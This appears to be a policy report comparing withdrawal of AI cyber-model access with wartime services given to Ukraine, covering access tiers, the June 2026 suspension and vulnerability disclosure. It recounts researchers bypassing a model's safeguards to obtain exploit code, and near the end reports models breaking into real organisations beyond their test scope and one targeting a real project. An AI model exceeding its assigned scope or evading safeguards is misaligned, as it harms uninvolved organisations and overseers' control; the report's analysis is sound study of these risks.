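Both companies' main restrictions begin at building a working exploit, the last stage that defenders and attackers share. A ministry that only wants to find and repair flaws can do most of its work before that stage. Both companies vet applicants more strictly for access from that stage on, and Anthropic reviews requests for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some requests are still refused at the highest level of access, and Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier.

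### From single flaws to whole attacks

An exploit for one program rarely gives intruders everything they want. They usually have to move from the first machine to others and gain more permissions, so a model that can only find flaws in code would be of limited use to them after the initial break-in.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out an attack with many steps. The Institute reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges. Anthropic, which relays the result, does not say how many attempts the model needed, so we know that it can finish such an attack but not how reliably. A real network may also have defenders who notice the intruder partway through.

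Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' attack skills, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15 per cent). On ExploitGym, where a model has to exploit a given vulnerability in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

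OpenAI also ran its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches, and work on other fixes continued.

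The access tier strongly affects how much of this ability a user can reach. On RemoteExploitBench, which targets business software such as GitLab, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them when OpenAI ran it with Blue access.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its assignment. In a test that placed a tempting service outside the permitted area, the model left the service alone 99.93 per cent of the time without any special instruction. This suggests the model is unlikely to go outside the permitted area during a penetration test, but the training offers much less protection against a user who gives it the wrong target.

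None of the four protective services in Ukraine could break into a computer, but a model with Red access can attack a test copy of the ministry's website and could attack a similar site elsewhere.

### What the recipient ends up with

Early access through Glasswing and Daybreak hands over a capability only in a limited sense. The recipient gets temporary use of the model, the findings it produces, and whatever skills and workflows the recipient builds around it. The recipient would get the model itself only if the developer released the model's weights or somebody stole them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

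Temporary use works like cloud hosting. The model stays on machines that Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company controls, and the recipient sends it work over the internet. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and charged per unit of text. The recipient can ask whatever the safeguards allow, so it has far more control than the owner of a website behind a filter.

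The recipient also has to expose its own material to the provider. India's national cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, recently gained access to Mythos but has kept its experiments small because it does not want to send sensitive government data to a model on somebody else's servers, an official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*). Ukraine's ministries accepted a similar exposure in 2022, but they were under threat of missile attack.

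Findings are easier to keep because they are ordinary files, which the ministry can store, copy or send to the vendor. What the files contain depends on the access arrangement. Anthropic argued in August that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only a patch or an alert. It therefore made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can have it scan code they own, but they can't ask it for an exploit. They still learn where the flaws are, because each finding comes with a category, a severity rating and a suggested repair.

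Some arrangements go further and bring early access close to a protective service. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf as a managed service, and the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI likewise lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering its models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

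Skills and workflows are the least visible part of what a recipient gains. Staff who spend six months with a strong model learn which code to examine first, how to phrase a request and how to spot a false alarm. Glasswing partners have written some of this down as reusable instructions, which Anthropic offers to qualifying security teams along with two tools. One divides a search among several copies of the model and sorts the findings, and the other identifies likely targets in a body of code. Anthropic designed the package to get better results from models already on general sale, so it is useful to teams that have never had access to Mythos.

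Under both programmes, the developers have kept the model itself, but recipients may not have to wait long for an equivalent. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

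## What stops and what remains when help is withdrawn

Anthropic and OpenAI can end a recipient's use of a model about as quickly as Cloudflare can stop filtering traffic to a website. A ministry that relied on the filter loses its protection immediately. A ministry that used the model can no longer use it to search for more flaws, but it keeps the patches it has installed, its list of flaws and any exploits it has saved.

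The table compares seven kinds of help, assuming that the provider stops without warning and that the recipient has no replacement ready.

| Help | What ends at once | What the recipient keeps | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic filtering | Screening of hostile requests | The website and a list of attacking addresses | Visitors, if an attack is under way |
| Cloud hosting | Programs and storage on the provider's machines | Any copies of the data elsewhere | Everyone who needs the records |
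| Satellite links | The connection | Terminals that no longer connect | Users with no other connection |
| Shared threat intelligence | New warnings and signatures | Earlier reports and signatures | The recipient, more so as attackers change methods |
| Model access | New searches, exploits and draft patches | Installed patches, findings and skills | The recipient's defenders and people who rely on them |
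| Model findings | Nothing | Every flaw and exploit on file | Owners of unrepaired software, if the findings leak or the holder uses them |
| Copied weights | Updates and support | A working model | Anyone the holder decides to attack |

### Filters and cloud hosting

If the filtering provider drops the ministry during the 100 Gbit/s attack described earlier, the ministry has to point its domain name back at its own server. The flood then fills its 1 Gbit/s link and crowds out nearly all genuine visitors. If no attack is under way, visitors may notice nothing. The harm can be severe but is usually short, because the ministry can put another provider's address in the same public record, often within a day. The filter also leaves the ministry with almost nothing it could use to attack anyone, so a provider that regrets protecting a client can end the service with little risk that the client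 will misuse what remains.

Leaving a cloud provider takes longer. A ministry that keeps only a spare copy of a register abroad can keep working from the original. If it runs the register there, officials can't look up a land title until someone retrieves the records and rebuilds the system elsewhere. The 10 petabytes that Amazon counted would take more than nine days to download even at 100 Gbit/s, a hundred times the speed of the ministry's link. A recipient in this position needs a notice period in its contract or a second copy outside the provider's control.

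The services also depend on one another. Early in the war, Ukrainian officials used Starlink to reach the state data they had moved to the cloud, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). An office with no other connection would have lost access to those records if it lost Starlink, even though the records were safe abroad.

### The Starlink shut-off of 2022

The same investigation describes the best-documented case of a firm withdrawing a service from Ukraine during the war. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were pushing Russian forces back towards Kherson. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in Kherson and other areas Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

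Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with one another, drones watching Russian positions went dark, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later took the town. At first, those who had lost their connection couldn't tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision made in California. Ukrainian officials called their counterparts at the Pentagon, who had few explanations.

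A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors, and referred Reuters to a statement that Starlink was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is strong because two named Ukrainians who were in the region at the time described it, though one said it lasted several hours and the other several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from the three anonymous sources, who believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Some senior US officials shared that worry.

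Reuters distinguishes this episode from a dispute over Crimea in the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had turned down a request to extend it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. The difference between refusing to extend coverage and shutting it off matters for judging a provider, because only a shut-off takes away a connection that troops have already built their plans around.

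Ukraine had little choice but to stay on good terms with SpaceX. In November 2022, weeks after the outage, Fedorov publicly said he trusted the service. No other satellite network could replace it even in 2025, when Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit and its nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650. Poland has bought about 25,000 terminals for Ukraine, roughly half the total there, and pays the subscriptions, but Ukraine still depends on SpaceX because the company controls the satellites. Poland's own armed forces use several satellite systems. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, explained that in wartime a country wants duplicate systems in case one fails.

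SpaceX can also withdraw its service selectively. In 2026, according to PBS News' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk*, Ukrainians could use Starlink in the parts of their country that Russia occupied, but Musk restricted its use inside Russia. SpaceX had also blocked unauthorised terminals earlier that year. A provider with this much control can stop one use of a service while keeping hospitals connected. It can also pressure a recipient without the embarrassment of cutting it off entirely.

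### Intelligence that goes out of date

When a firm stops sharing threat intelligence, the recipient keeps what it already has but gets no warnings from that firm about new attacks. If Microsoft had ended its help in April 2022, a Ukrainian computer with the signature for the Foxblade wiper would still have detected it, but would have missed a new wiper until somebody else wrote a signature. Few recipients could replace the warnings themselves because, as Schroeder and Dack observe, some private firms have security capabilities that only a handful of states can match.

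In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence-sharing and military aid, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to a portal for commercial satellite images. The case involves imagery rather than cyber intelligence. More than 55 partner nations can use the portal to view images bought by the US government. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that both the agency and Maxar, which hosts the portal, confirmed the suspension.

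The US government, Maxar's customer for this programme, decided who could use it, and Maxar said its other customer programmes had not changed. Several people in the industry told Breaking Defense that Ukraine could still buy images directly from commercial providers. The harm therefore depended on how quickly Ukraine could arrange and pay for these purchases. Ukraine could still use images it had already saved, although a photograph of a tank column may be useless within a day, while one of a fuel depot can stay useful for months.

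The suspension was part of a wider pause in intelligence-sharing, which Arab News describes as pressure on Zelenskyy to cooperate with American efforts to convene peace talks. Ukrainian media reported on 12 March, the day after US and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, that access had returned, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. The episode shows a government using a recipient's dependence as a bargaining tool, with a private company carrying out the decision. It is unclear from these events how much the images mattered to Kyiv compared with the weapons and other intelligence that Washington was also withholding.

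Wartime help therefore already included information that no provider could take back, and an AI developer can fairly point to this when critics object that nobody can take back a model's findings. But intelligence about Russian methods loses value when Russian hackers change them, while a finding about the ministry's photo-upload program stays valuable until the vendor writes a patch and other owners install it.

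### The suspension of June 2026

The clearest evidence about withdrawing AI access comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any of them could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers dispute whether export law applies to remote use of a model.

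The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). SpaceX, by contrast, could switch off Starlink by area.

Two news agencies saw copies of the letter and described its reasoning differently. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says he cited laws against such diversion but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

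Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, said that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* mentions one security researcher who said she had seen the Amazon report and thought the order disproportionate.

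Within two days, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test ways of working while they still had a head start on attackers. The suspension used up part of that head start. She also warned that restrictions on foreign nationals could split security teams and slow patching. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, was less worried about the model, because carrying out an attack takes much more than understanding a vulnerability. He thought stronger models might justify restrictions later.

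The shut-off reached the US government's own hackers, though how much access the National Security Agency (NSA) lost is uncertain. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous people. One said some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, went further, saying that the agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to test them, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

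By then, tests under Glasswing had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems, according to an Associated Press account in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). The testers kept any results they had recorded, and staff could keep repairing those systems without the model.

### Who kept access and who got it back

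At least some Glasswing partners could fall back on Mythos Preview, the version they had been using since April, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Only Cisco and the security firm Dragos, both American, officially confirmed that they could still use the preview. It is less clear what happened to foreign partners. heise online lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those that lost access, but it is uncertain whether ENISA had started using the preview.

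Cisco and Dragos could keep searching for flaws with a somewhat older model, while Ukrainian troops near Kherson had no earlier version of Starlink to fall back on. A developer can make a suspension much less disruptive by keeping a previous version running, as long as whoever ordered the suspension doesn't also suspend that version.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq (2026). He did not exempt Fable 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that losing access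 had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, and the first exemption did little to help them.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day with an extra filter against the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The model was therefore slightly less useful to some defenders than before.

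Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its wider group of partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had access by 10 September, following discussions between Anthropic and the European Commission.

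According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. A foreign ministry that plans its security work around Mythos therefore depends on an agreement between Anthropic and Washington to which the ministry isn't a party.

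After the ban, European officials held talks with the White House over access, which The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes as negotiating with the government that can switch the model off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports mixed reactions among allies, including criticism that Washington had pushed them away. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is a fair reading, since the order also took the model from the NSA. But it offers recipients limited comfort, because a ministry still loses the model even if the cutoff wasn't aimed at it, and Washington has now learned how quickly it could do the same on purpose.

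A recipient can't fully protect itself against losing access by signing up with two American developers. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. If the same government can restrict both suppliers, the recipient may lose both at once.

### What 200 findings are worth after access ends

The effect on the recipient's security depends on how many repairs it has finished when access ends. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ministry uses a model to confirm 200 flaws and patches 120 of them before losing access. The 120 patches would remain in place, but the ministry would have to fix the other 80 flaws without the model.

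The 120 patches keep working. The upload program still rejects an intruder's overlong file name, even if the ministry can no longer use the model that found the flaw. This is the largest practical difference between the patches and a traffic filter, which protects only while it is running.

The other 80 flaws remain open. If the ministry and its vendors fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, the number still open after *n* months is 80 × 0.9ⁿ. That leaves 72 after one month, about 58 after three, about 43 after six and about 23 after a year.

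Losing the model caused only part of this backlog. Suppose the ministry could have fixed 25 per cent of the remaining flaws each month with the model drafting and testing patches. About 14 would then be open after six months, so the withdrawal would account for nearly 30 of the 43. But if all 80 flaws are in programs that only vendors can repair, and the vendors are already working as fast as they can, the model might make no difference to the backlog. Anthropic's figures on slow patching suggest many real cases are closer to the vendor case.

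The ministry also loses the ability to look for undiscovered flaws. Its programmers will keep writing code after access ends, and some of it will contain mistakes. Attackers may gain access to stronger models in the meantime. The formula leaves out these effects, so it understates the harm of a long suspension and is more accurate for a short one. An interruption of under three weeks, like that of Fable 5 in June, would delay some repairs and searches but not undo any patches.

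Vendors will also know about whichever of the 80 open flaws the ministry has reported to them. Anthropic may have a record too, because it normally keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers would store this material on their own infrastructure and automated monitoring would run there. Until then, eligible customers who already have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic can keep that agreement. If a ministry without one lost access, a list of its weaknesses could remain on Anthropic's machines for up to 30 days.

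### When the provider wants to undo a mistake

If Anthropic ends access because it no longer trusts the ministry, the risk comes from unpatched flaws in software that others use and from the exploits that the ministry has saved. Anthropic would have no reason to regret a patched flaw in the ministry's own website. It can ask the ministry to delete the saved exploits but cannot check that every copy is gone. Even after a patch comes out, a saved exploit still works against systems whose owners have not installed it.

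The best remedy is to get the flaws repaired. If the developer's records show which flaws the ministry found, the developer can report them to the software's makers, and each patch that owners install makes the ministry's knowledge of the flaw less useful. Keeping these records worries honest recipients, but it helps the developer limit the damage if a recipient is dishonest. Patching takes time, however. In the example, 43 flaws would still be open after six months, and the ministry would know where each one was.

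Revocation is therefore least effective where granting access by mistake is most dangerous. If Cloudflare stops protecting a client it regrets helping, the client loses nearly all the benefit. A developer that revokes model access prevents further searches for vulnerabilities and new exploits. This helps a lot if the developer acts early, but after six months of heavy use the recipient may already have what it wanted. Developers can't justify a generous first decision by promising to reverse it later, as a filtering company reasonably could.

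A developer that hands over a copy of a model's weights cannot even stop further use. Suppose it gives the weights to a government, which runs the model in its own data centre so that no secret code has to leave the building. After revocation the government gets no updates or support, but officials can still use their copy to examine any program, including programs written years later. The copy will fall behind newer models, as GPT-6 Cyber's search of Firefox suggests, but it may still find many vulnerabilities in software that nobody has searched with a newer model.

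A recipient that fears another order like the Commerce Department's in June, which took effect immediately, may want the weights for this reason. Italy's government faced a similar problem when it considered Starlink for secure communications, and a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that "we need assurances that we can't be shut down". Handing over the weights would give a recipient that assurance, but the developer would lose the ability to correct a mistake. The developer could instead offer a notice period and guaranteed use of an older model, though neither would have bound the Commerce Department.

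## How help given for defence can serve attack

A recipient can misuse what it learns long before anyone considers withdrawing its access. For example, the ministry could exploit the overflow in its upload program to attack the vendor's Russian customers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote in April 2026 that the improvements that made Mythos Preview much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them.

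Help given for defence can lead to attacks in three ways. The recipient may decide to attack. Another agency of the same state, such as its foreign intelligence service, may obtain the recipient's findings. Or the model may break into systems outside its assignment without anyone asking it to. A developer can try to turn away applicants who plan attacks, but it can't know who will read a ministry's findings in two years' time, and vetting applicants won't stop the model from acting outside its assignment.

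Developers can't rely on the model to sort good requests from bad ones either. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and researchers at Amazon bypassed them within days.

### Ukraine's volunteer hackers

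On 26 February 2022, the day he asked Musk for Starlink, Fedorov also announced that Ukraine was creating an "IT Army". *Minister Fedorov* (Roschina, 2022) quotes his announcement on the messaging service Telegram, in which he appealed to developers, designers and copywriters as well as security specialists. He said "All operational tasks will be posted here", and the first task was already up. Fedorov's Ministry of Digital Transformation also reached an agreement with OpenAI in 2026.

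CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a profile from a US think tank, traces the idea to a meeting that month where Fedorov and Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur, discussed a volunteer corps to defend Ukraine's infrastructure. Aushev then worked with the Ministry of Defence to assemble 1,000 to 1,500 specialists who protected critical companies, while Fedorov set up a separate group to attack. The Atlantic Council instead says that an official at the Ministry of Defence phoned Aushev, and that the volunteers who answered his appeal both protected Ukrainian systems and disrupted Russian military communications. It is therefore unclear how much the defenders and attackers overlapped. Fedorov's own part is clear because he announced it himself.

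The IT Army mostly used DDoS attacks, the same kind of traffic flood that Google and Cloudflare were filtering for Ukrainian websites. Aushev and other Ukrainian security experts wrote the tools. Volunteers downloaded them from GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and ran them on cloud services. Microsoft was also one of the main defenders of Ukraine's networks. The tools broke GitHub's terms of service, but according to researchers whom CSIS cites, Microsoft left most of them online while banning those of pro-Russian groups.

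By early March 2022 the IT Army's Telegram channel had 290,000 followers, as Fortune (2022) reported, though many only watched. Analysts put the number of attacks at 2,000 by June. In the first days of the war, the IT Army shut down the websites of the Moscow Stock Exchange and of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In October it reportedly broke into Loesk, which supplies electricity to the Leningrad region, and caused outages there. It attacked Gazprombank in November. Fortune could not confirm a Ukrainian official's claim that attacks had also interrupted rail ticket sales in western Russia and telephone service in separatist territory.

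The state's role seems to have grown. CSIS says that by June 2022 analysts saw two parts: a public channel open to anyone, and an in-house team supposedly made up of defence and intelligence personnel. A Dutch hacker who took part said in September that 25 to 30 "generals" from the security service and other ministries organised the operations. This is one participant's account, and CSIS presents the official takeover as likely but not proven.

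So a state can be the victim of an invasion, defend its networks with foreign help and attack its enemy's banks, with the same minister involved throughout. A developer can't assume that a recipient who needs defence has no interest in attack. But the IT Army is weaker evidence about what Ukraine would do with an AI model. A flood requires many machines but no zero-day or exploit, so a model that finds flaws would have added little to most of these operations. It would have been far more useful against a target like Loesk, where the attackers had to get inside. Anthropic's rules forbid both floods and physical damage in every access tier, but the IT Army was already breaking GitHub's rules.

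### Starlink on drones

Starlink is the wartime service most like access to an AI model, because a soldier can use it in an attack with almost no extra work. Fortune (2023) reported that Ukraine's drone operations had no viable alternative to Starlink.

On 8 February 2023 Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukrainians had used it in ways that no agreement covered. Reuters' *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (2023) reports that the company had taken steps to stop the Ukrainian military from controlling drones through Starlink. But according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink terminals*, Shotwell said it was fine for soldiers to communicate through their terminals.

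Her distinction is hard to apply because the same link can carry a tank's position to an artillery crew and steering commands to a drone attacking that tank, and both help to destroy it. Defense One (2023) thought that SpaceX's objection was hard to reconcile with the company's work for the US military. Scott Kelly, a former astronaut, disputed the word "offensive". He wrote that defence against a genocidal invasion is survival, and Musk dismissed his remarks as "media & other propaganda", according to Fortune (2023).

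An AI developer has a similar problem, since a penetration tester and an intruder may ask for the same exploit in the same words. But SpaceX could prevent the next strike by blocking the terminal, because a drone pilot needs the connection during the flight, and the outage near Kherson had shown how much losing it could stop. A developer can't do the same with an exploit that a ministry has saved, because it will run without the developer's servers. Starlink also supplied only the link, and Ukraine had to find the drone and the explosives, whereas a working exploit is much closer to being the weapon.

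The case therefore gives only limited support to the argument from precedent. A developer can point out that some of the accepted help of 2022 did serve attack. But the provider tried to restrict that use once it had become common, and still had the means to restrict it.

### The choice over a zero-day

A ministry that doesn't want to attack anyone may still pass its findings to colleagues who do. Many governments employ people who protect their own networks alongside people who break into foreign ones, and the NSA does both. If the ministry tells its national security service about the overflow in the upload program, the service can report it to the vendor, whose patch will also protect the Russian customers. The service can instead keep the flaw for spying or attack, at the risk that somebody else finds it too.

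Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces a statement in which the White House cybersecurity coordinator of the time said he knew of no nation that disclosed every vulnerability it found. He compared full disclosure to "unilateral disarmament", because rivals would go on collecting flaws, probably different ones from those the United States disclosed. He also thought it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret, and said many nations did.

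The United States makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the charter for the process, disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. A case goes through these steps:

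1. An agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known and submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The NSA acts as secretariat.
2. Members of the Equities Review Board receive notice within one business day and say whether they have a stake, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017).
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation, as *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a law firm's summary, explains.
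4. The agencies look for a consensus, and the board then ratifies it or votes. This generally takes about two weeks in all.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year, as International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* describes.

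The board weighs the needs of defenders, the value of the flaw to spies, police and the military, the effect on business, and relations with other countries. It also has options between telling the vendor and telling nobody. Those in the White House charter include limiting the government's own use of the flaw, secretly telling allied governments about it, and giving certain organisations advice that protects them without revealing what is wrong.

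This is a reasonable check in principle. Ten organisations sit on the board, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. But software makers and their customers have no seat. Outsiders see an annual report with an unclassified summary, so they can't judge whether the board was right about any particular flaw.

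The process also depends on flaws arriving at a rate a committee can handle. If an agency confirmed 1,587 flaws, as many as reviewers confirmed in one batch of Anthropic's open-source findings, and the board could settle 20 every two weeks, the board would need about three years to settle them all. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to keep because AI will find so many more of them.

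A developer that gives a foreign ministry access to its model may have less protection than this. The coordinator claimed in 2017 that no other nation ran a process as advanced or as transparent. He was praising his own work, but a developer would be unwise to assume he was wrong. The developer can ask the foreign government who decides what to do with zero-days and whether officials who defend networks have a say.

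### What intelligence agencies have done with Mythos

In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's account of the story, *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt the model to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

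TechSpot says it was unclear whether Mythos had played any part in active campaigns or whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. The agency probably wanted Mythos for attack as well as defence, but no public evidence connects the model to a particular intrusion abroad.

At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither restriction covers breaking into foreign networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* suggests that Anthropic probably saw no conflict with its values, since it had always spoken of protecting US citizens. If so, a developer may knowingly accept attacks by its own government while objecting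 to attacks by others.

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia claimed that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a testing exercise under Glasswing. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

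The two accounts differ over the step from finding the overflow to getting in. Warner was passing on secondhand information and the official spoke anonymously, so neither account is strong evidence for the details. The narrower version is safer to rely on because both accounts support it. In that version, a government was looking for holes in its own networks, which is defensive work. But any holes in commercial software would also exist in other countries' networks, and the agencies that ran the exercise break into such networks as part of their work.

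### What secrecy costs everyone else

When Cloudflare filters traffic for a ministry in Kyiv, a hospital in Warsaw is no less safe. Monitoring can even help the hospital, because if Microsoft finds a wiper in Lviv, the hospital may receive its signature. But when a government keeps a software flaw secret, the vendor doesn't know to fix it, so every customer stays exposed, including those with no part in the war.

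Suppose that 10,000 organisations run the upload program and that 200 of them are in Russia. To keep a way into those 200, Ukraine's security service would have to leave the other 9,800 unprotected. It could quietly protect the ministry by blocking long file names on the ministry's server, but it could hardly send the same advice to thousands of other customers without giving the secret away. Being able to protect the ministry also makes secrecy more tempting, because the people who make the choice no longer run the risk.

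How dangerous this is depends on how soon somebody else finds the flaw. If the chance is 2 per cent a month, the chance that somebody finds it within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. At 10 per cent a month, it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. These monthly rates are invented, but stronger models should raise the real ones. The NSA uses the phrase "nobody but us" for vulnerabilities it believes only the United States can exploit. If Anthropic is right that many other companies will soon have models like Mythos, fewer flaws will fit that description, and those that do may not fit it for long.

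Theft is the other danger. The NSA told Microsoft about one flaw only after discovering that someone had stolen the agency's exploit for it, according to International Business Times. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the US government lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used widely against victims in the United States and abroad. Most ministries that might receive a model have far less experience of guarding secrets than the NSA.

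Early access can also benefit third parties far more than a filter does. If the ministry reports the overflow promptly, all 10,000 customers can install the patch. Whether third parties gain or lose therefore depends on what the recipient does with each finding. A developer could make prompt reporting to vendors a condition of access, but a state at war has reason to resist that condition because the patch would also protect the 200 customers in Russia.

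### When nobody orders the attack

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Kumari also describes a test in which Mythos 5 ignored risks and targeted a real project on GitHub.

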